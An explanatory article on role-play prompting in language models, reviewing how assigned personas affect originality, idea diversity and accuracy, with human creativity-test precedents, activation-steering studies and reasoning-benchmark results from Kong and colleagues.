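# Role-play prompting and creativity in language models: what assigning a role changes and what it does not

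## What role-play prompting is and how its effects are measured

Role-play prompting means telling a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one piece of a word after another, to answer as a stated person, profession or character. The instruction is called a role-play prompt, or role prompt, and the description of the character inside it is called the persona. A persona can be anything from one word to a full biography. For example, "You are a scientist" typed above a question is a role prompt, and so is a page about a cheerful helper named Sam at the start of a company's instructions to its customer-service bot. Some people use role prompts in the hope of getting more accurate answers, and others hope for more inventive ones. Evidence that a role prompt improves accuracy does not show that it improves inventiveness, or the reverse.

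### Five role prompts for one task

Listing uses for an empty tin can is a small enough task to show the main forms side by side.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare profession | "You are a sculptor. List five uses for a tin can." |
| Named person | "You are Steve Jobs. List five uses for a tin can." |
| Biography | "You are a retired ship's cook, aged 61. You repair radios, keep bees and hate waste. You grew up in a house where nobody threw out a jar. List five uses for a tin can." |
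| Role in the system prompt | The developer's standing instructions contain "You are a product designer who works with scrap metal." The user asks only for five uses for a tin can. |
| Several roles at once | "A sculptor, a nurse and a mountaineer each propose uses for a tin can, then agree on the best five." |

The forms differ in how much the user supplies. A prompt can simply name Steve Jobs because the model's training data includes a great deal of text about him, but the ship's cook exists only in the prompt and needs the extra sentences. *Give Claude a role*, an older help page from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, recommended the long form on the grounds that more information about a role lets the model embody it better.

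A system prompt is text that an application's developer places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. OpenAI calls this text the developer message and trains its models to give it priority over what users type. It compares the developer message to a function in a program, and the user's messages to the arguments passed to that function. A role assigned in the system prompt affects every answer in the application. When there are several roles, one model can write all of them in a single reply, or separate copies of the model can each play one role and read what the others wrote.

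### What a role has to beat

The sculptor's list shows little about the role's effect unless it is compared with lists that the same model wrote without the role. The obvious comparison is a no-role baseline, the same task with no persona, but this baseline can itself include a role. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave creativity tests to 22 language models and kept the default system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant". That prompt assigns a role too, though a bland one, so an experimenter who replaces it with "You are a sculptor" is comparing two roles.

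A second comparison, with a plain instruction, matters more and is easier to forget. A plain instruction states what the user wants without assigning a role, as in "List five uses for a tin can that are rare and surprising." Personas often imply such a request. For example, addressing the model as "the most inventive designer alive" suggests that the user wants unusual answers. If the designer prompt beats the no-role baseline but only ties with the plain instruction, the implied request explains the improvement and the role itself added nothing.

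Assigning a role also makes the prompt longer. The ship's cook adds some thirty words, and extra words can change a model's output whatever they are about. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, cite earlier findings that small changes of phrasing can alter outputs substantially, and they tried two wordings of each of their tests for that reason. Extra length can also lower scores. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent in a sample of the company's internal coding tests. Those were coding tasks, the trimming also removed repeated instructions, and OpenAI calls the figures directional. Still, when a biography lowers a score, its length may be the cause. Experimenters can check this with a control prompt of equal length that describes no person, such as thirty words about the weather.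 Some use a nonsense persona for a similar purpose.

Running each prompt once and keeping the better list is also not enough, because the result depends partly on chance. Haase and colleagues tested 14 models and found that the same model, given the same prompt, produced answers ranging from below the human average to original.

### What the laboratories advise

The companies that build the models now generally promise less from roles than they once did. An older Anthropic page called role prompting "the most powerful way to use system prompts" and promised "Enhanced accuracy" in complex work such as legal analysis. It supported this with pairs of sample answers. In one pair, the user asks for the risks in a software licence. Without a role, the model's answer is that the agreement "seems standard", but when assigned the role of General Counsel of a large technology company, it advises the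 client not to sign. However, the prompt with the role also includes the fact that the software will run the company's core data infrastructure, and a request for a professional opinion. Either addition could explain the sterner answer, and the pair meets none of the criteria given above for testing the effect of a role.

Anthropic's current *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, says that a role in the system prompt "focuses Claude's behavior and tone" and that one sentence is enough to make a difference. It no longer claims that a role improves accuracy. Its example is a coding assistant that specialises in Python.

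The roles OpenAI recommends are closer to job descriptions than to characters. Its general guide has developers open their message with a section headed "Identity", covering the assistant's purpose, style and goals, and suggests defining the agent's role in coding work. The template in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* begins with one or two sentences on the model's function, context and job. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* presented this template as the return of a practice "once dismissed as outdated". In the GPT-5.5 guide, OpenAI also warns developers against using personality to make up for unclear goals or missing instructions. For GPT-5.6, the company added that labels such as "friendly" are ambiguous and that developers do better to describe the writing choices they want. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* has advice on initiative, writing style, delegation and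 testing, but none on choosing a persona.

Google makes the most direct claim about creativity, telling users of its office software, "To encourage creativity, assign a role." It suggests the head of a creative department at a leading advertising agency, but gives no measurements to support this tip. Google's *Prompting best practices* defines the persona as "The expertise you want AI to draw from". Its sample improvement has the same fault as Anthropic's contract example, in that it changes nearly everything at once. A vague request about the restaurant industry becomes a request to a restaurant marketing expert for a bulleted list of what shapes price and quality expectations in fast-casual restaurants. Google now gives roles less emphasis in its advice to software developers. An earlier version of its cloud guide listed "Assign a role" as a best practice, but Google removed it from that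 list in a newer version, where persona remains an optional component that can also influence tone.

### Correct, creative, or varied

Advice of this kind tends to promise better results without specifying what is better. At least three things could be.

Researchers can mark answers to factual questions, such as whether a steel can sticks to a magnet, against a key. There is no key for uses of a tin can, so the usual standard is the one Haase and colleagues give for human creativity, that an idea be new and useful. These two qualities need separate scores because an idea can have one without the other, such as building a submarine out of one tin can, which is original but wouldn't work. Originality is how unusual an idea is compared with the common answers to the same task, and utility is how well it would work.

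Diversity is how much the outputs in a set differ from one another. It is a property of the whole set, so every idea can improve while diversity falls. Suppose four people each ask a model for one use for a tin can, first with no role and then with "You are an instrument maker". The originality ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 5, are invented for illustration.

| User | No role | Rating | Instrument maker | Rating |
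|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pencil holder | 1 | One-string fiddle with the can as its body | 4 |
| Second | Plant pot | 1 | Thumb piano mounted on the can | 4 |
| Third | Flour scoop | 2 | Chime tuned by the water level inside | 4 |
| Fourth | Candle lantern | 2 | Drum that plays under a dripping gutter | 5 |

The average rating rises from 1.5 to 4.25, and each user has reason to be pleased. A toy company that pooled the four answers would have less reason, because all four ideas are now musical instruments, whereas before there was one each for the desk, the garden, the kitchen and the porch. Conversely, four users with different dull personas might get four dull ideas that have nothing in common.

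Wenger and Kenett describe an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers who had help from a GPT model produced more creative stories than writers working alone, but the helped stories were more similar to one another. Wenger and Kenett found much the same when models answered by themselves. Individually, the models scored as well as people or better, but their answers were more alike than people's. An experimenter who rates each output separately will miss this similarity.

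### The creativity tests

Most of the evidence on roles and creativity comes from tests that psychologists designed for people. The oldest one regularly used in this research is J. P. Guilford's Alternative Uses Task (AUT), in which people list as many creative uses as they can think of for a common object, typically something like a tin can. Wenger and Kenett used a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants, so that the result would not depend on any one object.

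The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking cover a broader range of tasks. In *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted seven of the verbal tasks for models. These include thinking of unusual uses for an object, describing the consequences of an imagined event, suggesting improvements to a product, and writing a short story.

Scorers of both tests look at the same four criteria:

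- Fluency is the number of relevant ideas.
- Flexibility is the variety of categories they come from. A pencil holder and a paintbrush jar count twice for fluency and, for most scorers, once for flexibility.
- Originality is the rarity of the ideas.
- Elaboration is the amount of detail.

Utility is not on the list, so an experimenter who cares about it has to add it. Fluency loses most of its meaning with a language model, which will produce five uses or fifty depending on the prompt. It can also distort the other scores. Haase and colleagues note that fluency scores correlate strongly with originality scores, so a longer list of uses may be scored as more original.

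The Divergent Association Task (DAT) asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated in meaning as possible, excluding proper nouns and phrases. People get four minutes. Software then computes how far apart each pair of words is in meaning, so "cat, treaty, gravel" is a better start than "cat, dog, hamster". The test is quick and needs no human judgment, but a high score doesn't show that someone can think of a good use for an object such as a tin can.

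It is uncertain how well these tests measure creativity, even in people. They all target divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas, and mostly leave out choosing among ideas and refining them. Haase and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which divergent thinking correlated at 0.27 with other measures related to creativity. That was the strongest link of any individual trait examined, but it corresponds to only about 7 percent of the variance. It is also disputed whether tests built for human minds apply to models at all. Wenger and Kenett avoid this question by comparing the answers as text and drawing no conclusion about a model's inner creativity. The same approach seems right for role experiments. If a sculptor prompt raises an AUT score, researchers can report that the answers changed measurably without deciding whether the model became more creative.

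### Who or what does the scoring

Human raters traditionally score creativity tests; for the Torrance tests, these are trained psychologists working from a manual. Raters can tell a clever use for an object from a silly one, which no automatic method does reliably, but they are slow and expensive, so studies that depend on them cover few answers. Such small samples are a serious problem when a model's output varies as much from run to run as Haase and colleagues found.

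An LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' outputs, can rate far more answers than a human panel could. Zhao and colleagues had six models answer 700 questions and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, score every answer on all four criteria, for a total of 16,800 scores. The main weakness is that every score depends on one model's preferences. GPT-4 had also written the questions, from examples, and a judge may favour the kind of prose that models like itself produce. Zhao and colleagues compared its ratings with human ones and reported that they were consistent, but scores can still be too high to show improvement. On the product-improvement task, GPT-3.5 averaged 5 out of 5 for fluency, 4.97 for flexibility and 4.98 for elaboration, which left almost no room for a role prompt to show a gain on those criteria. Originality, at 4.62, left more.

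The third method is embedding similarity. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two texts *a* and *b* is then

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. Wenger and Kenett used this distance for two purposes. To score the originality of one answer, they measured how far it lay from the prompt. To score the diversity of a group, they joined all the uses that one respondent gave for an object into a single string and measured its distance from every other respondent's string.

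The method is cheap and repeatable, but it doesn't measure whether an answer makes sense. "Use the tin can as a parliament" would score high on originality because its meaning is far from "tin can". Distance from the prompt doesn't quite measure rarity either, since half the respondents might give the same far-fetched answer. Wording can also affect the results. If every model starts each use with "Making a", the answers will look more alike than their ideas are. Wenger and Kenett chose tests with short, structured answers partly to limit that problem. Another way to avoid it is to count the categories that a set of ideas covers.

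*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) uses embeddings to compare a model's set of answers with a set that people gave. In its example, the task is to list uses for a rope. People suggest lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. The model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. Coverage is the share of human answers that the model's answers come close to, which here is 3/4. The in-boundary rate is the share of the model's answers that fall near a human one, which here is 2/3.

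Reporting both coverage and the in-boundary rate reveals a trade-off that a single diversity score would hide. Yang and colleagues ran five small and mid-sized open models on the AUT at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 increased average coverage from 0.21 to 0.50, compared with 0.89 for a fresh sample of people, but lowered the in-boundary rate from 0.97 to 0.92. The answers outside the human range might be new ideas or nonsense. Yang and colleagues suspect that they are less useful, but the distances alone cannot confirm this.

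## Why a role might change what a model writes: theory and evidence from inside models

People took creativity tests in character long before anyone gave a language model a role. In the 1960s, the psychologist Liam Hudson had schoolchildren take a divergent thinking test while imagining themselves as either diligent scientists or eccentric artists, and scores were lower in the scientist role. Dumas and Dunbar (2016), in *The Creative Stereotype Effect*, tested the idea in a controlled experiment, the closest human precedent for role prompting.

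### The eccentric poet and the rigid librarian

Dumas and Dunbar recruited 96 undergraduates, in equal numbers from biology, physics, art and theatre, and gave them two minutes to list uses for each of ten objects. They asked 32 students to imagine being an eccentric poet and 32 to imagine being a rigid librarian, and gave the other 32 only the general instructions. Pilot tests had shown that students thought of poets as uninhibited and librarians as inflexible. Software measured how far each use was in meaning from its object. The originality score was the average distance for each object, added up over the ten objects.

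| Condition | Average number of uses | Average originality score |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid librarian | 60.3 | 7.16 |
| No role | 77.9 | 7.63 |
| Eccentric poet | 92.2 | 8.03 |

All three differences in originality were statistically significant. For the number of uses, only the difference between poet and librarian was significant. The students' fields of study made no detectable difference, so the physics students were about as original as the art students. In a second experiment, 105 psychology students played both roles, listing uses for five objects in each, and averaged 34.9 uses as poets and 27.5 as librarians.

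The experiment did not compare the roles with a plain instruction to be creative. The word "eccentric" by itself suggests giving odd answers, and Dumas and Dunbar cite earlier evidence that telling people to be creative works. They also leave open whether the adjective or the occupation caused the effect. They did not score how useful the answers were, so some of the poets' extra originality may have been silliness.

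Even if the study were flawless, its result might not carry over to a model. Dumas and Dunbar suggest that students can think of strange uses for a fork but hold them back, and that playing a poet removes this constraint. A model has no embarrassment to overcome, and it does not run out of time after listing sixty uses. Thirty-two students playing the same poet also have different memories, whereas 32 sessions with the same poet prompt all draw on one model.

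### How a persona changes the probabilities

At each step, a language model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If *x* is the task, *c* the persona and *y* an answer of *T* tokens, the probability of the whole answer is

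$$p(y \mid x, c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) writes the same distribution with an extra symbol, θ, for the model's parameters, the numbers that training has fixed. A role prompt changes *c* and leaves θ alone, so the model learns nothing from it that outlasts the conversation.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of the persona on any one answer:

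$$p(y \mid x, c) = p(y \mid x) \times \frac{p(c \mid x, y)}{p(c \mid x)}$$

This is exact only if all the model's probabilities come from a single consistent distribution over texts, which is only roughly true of real models. The fraction measures how strongly the answer points to that kind of speaker. Suppose, with invented figures, that one answer in 500 proposes turning a tin can into a drum when the prompt has no role, and that people who propose drums are 20 times as likely as the average writer to be instrument makers. Adding "You are an instrument maker" to the prompt raises the drum's probability to one in 25. A pencil holder, which instrument makers propose half as often as the average writer, might fall from 30% of answers to 15%. Both ideas were already possible without the role, and a user could have got the drum by running the plain prompt a few hundred times.

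So a role cannot supply a fact that has left no trace in the model's parameters, though it might bring out one that the default wording tends to miss. The formula also treats a role the same way as a plain instruction, since both are text in the prompt. A role has an advantage only where it picks out answers that are hard to ask for directly. For example, it is easy to ask for "rare and surprising" answers, but harder to spell out the habits a retired ship's cook has with tin cans.

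### Dialogue as role play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as a model that continues a script. The script opens with a character description and sample dialogue that the user does not see, followed by the user's message and a cue for the character's next line. The most plausible continuation is what such a character would say, judging by the novels, screenplays, interviews and other text in the training data. On this account, the helpful assistant is also a character, and the prompt "You are a sculptor" changes that character.

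The comparison with an actor goes wrong in one respect, as Shanahan and colleagues point out. An actor has studied one definite character beforehand. A model is closer to an improviser, because the text so far fits many characters and each new line rules some of them out. They call the characters simulacra and the whole set a superposition. In symbols, with *s* running over possible speakers,

$$p(y \mid x, c) = \sum_s p(s \mid x, c)\, p(y \mid x, c, s)$$

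"You are a sculptor" leaves open whether the sculptor is famous, lazy or nineteen years old. A full biography leaves less open.

They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the model to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) applies this account to role prompts and treats their purpose as making the model favour the simulacra that suit a task.

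The account also implies that a model playing a character takes on the character's limits. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. Asked for the reigning champions, it names France, as a well-informed person would have done in 2018. By the same logic, a persona who would plausibly not know an answer could make a model answer wrongly even when the model has the right answer.

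Shanahan and colleagues described raw models, before the further training that turns them into products, and took no position on whether simulacra exist as anything identifiable inside the network. Marks and colleagues more recently proposed the persona selection model for finished products. *LLM Persona Unlearning* summarises it as the view that post-training (everything done to a model after it has learned to predict text) selects one Assistant persona from the many available and refines it.

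### Why default answers converge

Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to creativity tests are more alike than people's. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, trace this similarity through the stages of training and using a model. In pre-training, the model learns from the text of millions of people and merges it into a single distribution. Post-training then pushes the model towards answers that human raters prefer, based on their pooled ratings. When someone uses the model, it samples from the resulting distribution, and its answers reflect the centre of that distribution more than any one person's habits.

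The pooling of text cannot be the whole explanation. If a model reproduced the pool faithfully, drawing one answer from it would be like picking a writer at random and asking that writer for an idea, and a hundred sessions would be about as varied as a hundred writers. Something has to concentrate the distribution. Casting the model as one assistant character is a candidate, since it puts most of the weight on a single kind of speaker. Preference training is another, and a little arithmetic shows how strong its effect can be. In a standard formulation, the ideal result of this training is

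$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model beforehand, *r* is a score that stands in for the raters' preferences, and β sets how closely the new model must stay to the old one. Suppose a model proposes a pencil holder 60 percent of the time and a lantern 40 percent, the pencil holder scores one point higher, and β is 0.5. The odds go from 1.5 to 1 to about 11 to 1, and the pencil holder now turns up in 92 percent of sessions. Raters who would have preferred the lantern leave almost no mark.

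Deng and colleagues based their diagnosis on theory and earlier studies, not on a comparison of models before and after each stage of training. Their diagnosis is consistent with a remark by Shanahan and colleagues that the guardrails added by such training can reduce a model's creativity.

### Personas as sampling cues

Groups of people avoid converging on the same ideas because each member knows different things, a division Deng and colleagues call knowledge partitioning. A birdwatcher asked for a fitness product might suggest a hiking app that plans routes around seasonal migration, while a software engineer who dislikes exercise might suggest turning workouts into a game. A hundred sessions with the same model all draw on the same knowledge, so they tend to start from the same few ideas.

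Deng and colleagues argue that a persona can restore the division by acting as a sampling cue, which starts the session in a part of the model's knowledge that other sessions do not reach. A persona does not pass on anyone's talent, so whether Elon Musk is more inventive than a retired politician should not affect the variety of ideas. Famous innovators may even be a poor choice, because the training text so often mentions them together that their personas start sessions in similar parts of the model's knowledge. This account is compatible with Dumas and Dunbar's, in which the poet role helped because students associate poets with creativity. The poet role raised the originality of individuals, while the sampling cue is supposed to raise the diversity of a set of ideas.

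A second obstacle within a session is fixation, the tendency of early ideas to narrow later ones. Psychologists have long observed it in people. Product developers, for instance, come up with fewer new ideas just after seeing existing products, and their ideas are closer to what they saw. Models can fixate too, because each idea they write becomes part of the text from which they predict the next. If the first fitness product is a gadget that tracks progress, sensors and tracking are likely to recur down the list. A persona may deepen the problem, since it also stays in the prompt and affects every token. A model playing the birdwatcher, for example, might start with an unusual idea and then keep proposing things to do with birds.

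To reduce fixation, Deng and colleagues recommend a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps before its final answer. The model first writes only short titles, then revises them to be bolder and more different from one another, and finally expands them. Short titles leave less text for the model to imitate in later ideas, and the model is explicitly told to depart from the pattern when it revises them.

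Deng and colleagues derived five predictions from all this, and their own experiments largely supported them:

- Giving each session a different persona should increase diversity across sessions.
- Ordinary people picked at random should increase it more than celebrated innovators.
- Models should show fixation within a session, as people do, and a persona may make it worse.
- The procedure with revised titles should reduce fixation in models, though perhaps not in people, who find it hard to drop an idea on command.
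- Personas and revised titles together should give the most diverse set.

Three more predictions follow from the earlier accounts. If a role only shifts probabilities, it should not help with questions whose answers the model lacks, and a plain instruction describing the same answers should work as well. If dialogue is role play, assigning the model an ignorant character should make its answers less accurate. The eight predictions do not include a role making ideas more useful.

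### Roles as directions inside the model

These accounts concern a model's input and output text. When a model's parameters are public, researchers can also study the computation in between. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Researchers average the activations from answers written in a role, then subtract the average activation for ordinary answers. The difference is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can measure how far a new answer's activations lie along this direction, or steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it writes.

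Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped 275 roles this way in three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 240 questions under five prompts for every role, and an LLM judge discarded answers that were not in character. The direction along which the roles differed most was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters lay at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The models' default character was almost at the consultants' end of this direction, but towards the middle on the other main directions. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to this default.

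Popular role prompts therefore differ widely in how far they move a model from its default. The professions used most at work lie close to it. Given a role such as lawyer or debugger, the models typically still described themselves as AI systems. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked for its name, it gave its own. After Lu and colleagues steered it away from the Assistant end, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Steering further often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

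Part of this structure exists before post-training, as the persona selection model would suggest. Lu and colleagues took the axis from finished models and used it to steer the raw versions, which have had no training as assistants. The raw models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals when steered towards the Assistant end. The raw Llama model also called itself creative, curious or open-minded less often. This hints that the default character is cautious, but the other raw model described itself differently on other traits, and self-descriptions don't measure creative work.

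A role prompt leaves part of the model's default character in place. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) broke the activations of a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, into features, recurring components that researchers can often label by seeing what happens when they amplify them. The model either answered emotional messages, as itself or as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy), or wrote stories. At the middle of the three layers examined, the default assistant shared 44 features with the role-played characters and only 7 with the stories. The roles also added features for tone and, in the later layer, for subject matter such as animals or teaching. In that layer, Danilov and colleagues counted 26 subject-matter features in the role-play answers and 7 in the default ones. These additions would be expected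 if a role acts as a sampling cue, although none of the messages asked for creative work.

Playing a character also seems to leave most of a model's knowledge intact. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters, some of them real people and some typical figures of an era. A model playing Charles Darwin, for example, can say that light waves travel through an invisible aether, a false claim that Darwin would have accepted. They then applied a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations. The prompts succeeded completely in making the model identify as the character, but changed the probe's readings little. Still, for all 15 characters, the role lowered the probe's scores less for false claims the character would have accepted than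 for false claims on similar topics the character would have rejected.

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the probe may respond to how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than to whether it is true. If their reading is right, a wrong answer given in character doesn't show that the model lacks the right one. An expert persona works through the same kind of prompt, so it would also be surprising if it added knowledge.

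### Creativity and factual accuracy

None of these measurements concerns creativity directly. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) looked for a creativity direction in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen and Llama families. They had each model write short stories from 50 sets of three words under two instructions. One was to write a novel story and avoid the obvious plot, so a story from "petrol, diesel, pump" could not be about a visit to a filling station. The other was to write a straightforward story. They defined the creativity direction as the average difference in the model's activations between the two sets of stories.

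Steering along this direction made the stories more surprising, by an automatic measure, and answers to trivia questions less accurate. Steering the opposite way did the reverse. In one model, accuracy was 45.0 percent without steering, 33.8 percent with the strongest steering towards creativity and 50.0 percent with the strongest steering away from it. In the other, the figures were 50.2, 44.0 and 54.2 percent. In the first model, accuracy fell by 11 points while the surprise score rose only slightly, from 0.079 to 0.083.

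Glazer and colleagues built a second direction, for factuality, from correct and incorrect trivia answers. They then tried both directions on the AUT and the DAT.

| Test and model | No steering | Towards creativity | Away from factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUT, Qwen | 10.08 | 10.51 | 10.97 |
| AUT, Llama | 19.29 | 28.57 | 22.38 |
| DAT, Qwen | 68.10 | 73.67 | 70.61 |
| DAT, Llama | 74.65 | 74.36 | 74.53 |

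Both interventions raised scores in three of the four rows and left Llama's DAT score about where it was. The creativity direction is also close to the direction of wrong answers, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, where 1 would mean the two directions were the same and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between creativity and correctness is built into how these models represent text, but results from two fairly small models can't establish that. The cosine between the creativity direction and the direction of wrong answers is 0.74, so a creativity direction of length 1 still has a component of length 0.67 perpendicular to the direction of wrong answers. Nobody has tested whether steering along that component alone would give more creative text without the errors.

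The experiment's main limitation for role prompting is that neither of the story instructions used to find the direction included a persona. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether "You are an eccentric poet" moves activations the same way. If it does, a model given that prompt should produce more original uses for a fork and also more wrong answers to trivia questions.

### What steering leaves open about prompts

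Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, compared steering with the prompts it is meant to imitate. They extracted directions for six occupations, again from small Qwen and Llama models, and included similar occupations, such as a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law, to make the task hard. The directions were reliable. Thirty repeated extractions agreed closely, and the directions for the lawyer and the professor were clearly distinct, about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 in Llama.

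Reliable directions did not guarantee control over the output. An LLM judge decided whether each answer was coherent and fully in role. In Qwen, at the usual randomness setting, steering raised the share of such answers from 9.3 to 32.0 percent, about the same as with a role prompt. But on questions from the role's own field, the prompt succeeded 80.0 percent of the time and steering only 55.6 percent. Although Llama's directions were well separated, steering worked only when the model always chose the most likely next token, and even then it added just 7 points. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues could not find the cause.

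The method of extraction also leaves out some of what prompts do. Lu and colleagues built their directions from answers that a judge had accepted as being in character, as did Sampedro Mazon and colleagues. Such a direction describes successful role play and excludes the answers in which the prompt had little or no effect, which people who use role prompts also get.

Finally, the judge in this comparison scored how well an answer fitted the role. An answer can sound like a mergers lawyer's and be wrong, or sound like a sculptor's and propose something unoriginal, such as a pencil holder. To find out whether a role improves answers, researchers have to give models the prompt itself and score the answers for accuracy, originality or diversity.

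## Benchmark experiments on reasoning

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Reasoning benchmarks use questions that a model has to work out rather than recall, such as arithmetic word problems. The belief that roles improve reasoning comes largely from *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which tested a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and reported higher accuracy with role-play prompts on 10 of 12 benchmarks. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-3.5, so the scores are out of date, but later researchers have reused the benchmarks and often the prompts.

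### The two-turn role prompt

Most role prompts put the role and the question in a single message, but Kong and colleagues spread them over two turns. For maths, the user's first message tells the model that it is "an excellent math teacher" who always teaches problems correctly, and that the user is one of its students. The model accepts the role ("Let's dive into the world of mathematics and explore its wonders together!"). Kong and colleagues sampled several such replies, kept the one that seemed most immersed in the role, and placed the same exchange above every question, so the model answered each one as if it had already agreed to be the teacher.

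The role varied by task. For a benchmark about coin flips, the model played the coin. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with no role, with "Let's think step by step" added to the question, and with the role.

| Benchmark | Task | No role | Step by step | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Letter | Join the last letters of four names | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 |
| Coin Flip | Say whether a coin ends heads up | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
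| Shuffled Objects | Track items through a series of swaps | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice maths | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | 75.3 | 76.3 | 83.8 |
| CSQA | Common sense | 74.5 | 68.8 | 77.2 |
| AddSub | Arithmetic word problems | 88.6 | 86.6 | 91.1 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 |
| Date Understanding | Work out dates | 67.8 | 65.9 | 69.9 |
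| StrategyQA | Common sense, yes or no | 66.0 | 65.8 | 67.0 |
| SingleEq | Arithmetic word problems | 98.2 | 96.9 | 98.0 |
| MultiArith | Arithmetic word problems | 97.3 | 95.0 | 97.0 |

The gains from assigning a role ranged from 60.4 points on Last Letter to zero on SingleEq and MultiArith, where the model already answered almost every question correctly. Accuracy was also higher with the role than with the step-by-step sentence on nine of the twelve benchmarks.

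### Role or written-out reasoning

Kojima and colleagues found in 2022 that the step-by-step sentence raised scores on many benchmarks, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a prompt written for the particular task often did better. The sentence works because once the model has written down an intermediate result, it can use that result in the next step. According to *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), the sentence raised the score of a version of GPT-3 on MultiArith from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. In 2023, the model that Kong and colleagues used scored 97.3 percent on the same benchmark without the sentence, because further training had taught it to write out arithmetic unprompted.

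That training had not covered every kind of task. When asked to join the last letters of "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian", GPT-3.5 with no role immediately answered "saznln". When given the role of a teacher, it went through the names one at a time and got the correct answer, "sann". Kong and colleagues found that the model wrote out its reasoning unprompted on nine of the twelve benchmarks. The three exceptions are the top three rows of the table. On those three, the role added 41 points on average and the step-by-step sentence added 36. On the other nine, the role added 3.2 points and the sentence subtracted 0.9.

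Most of the reported gain, then, came from getting the model to show its work. Some of the role prompts come close to instructing it to do so. The Shuffled Objects prompt casts the model as a recorder who will "fully record the whole process", which amounts to an instruction to work step by step.

The 3.2 points still need explaining, and about two-thirds of them come from AQuA and SVAMP. In one SVAMP problem, Robin has 21 packages of gum and 45 of candy, with 9 pieces in each, and the task is to count the pieces of candy. GPT-3.5 counted the gum too and answered 594, both with no role and with the step-by-step sentence. In the teacher role, it began by restating what the student wanted to know and got the correct answer, 405. The role may therefore have improved the model's working as well as lengthened it.

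Mathematical expertise explains little of this. On AQuA, a police officer and a farmer each scored 59.8 percent, one question behind a mathematician. Characters described as bad at maths did worse than a prompt with no role, with 51.6 percent for a careless student and 45.3 percent for a "math rookie". This fits the prediction that playing an ignorant character makes answers less accurate, although both prompts also describe the character as making mistakes.

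The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the role itself. Kong and colleagues got 57.1 percent on AquA by only telling the model to be a maths teacher. They got 63.8 percent when they also praised the teacher, cast the user as a student and included a reply in which the model accepted the role. They compared four versions of the prompt on the same 254 questions used for the final score, so the best version's score is probably partly due to chance.

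Kong and colleagues checked whether the extra length was responsible. On Last Letter, the role-setting message alone scored 60.8 percent. Adding a polite but generic reply from the model raised this to between 69.4 and 75.6 percent, depending on the reply, and using the in-character reply instead raised it to 84.2 percent. They attribute the further gain to immersion in the role. However, the in-character reply also repeats the task (making new words by joining last letters) and the generic replies don't, so the repetition could account for the difference.

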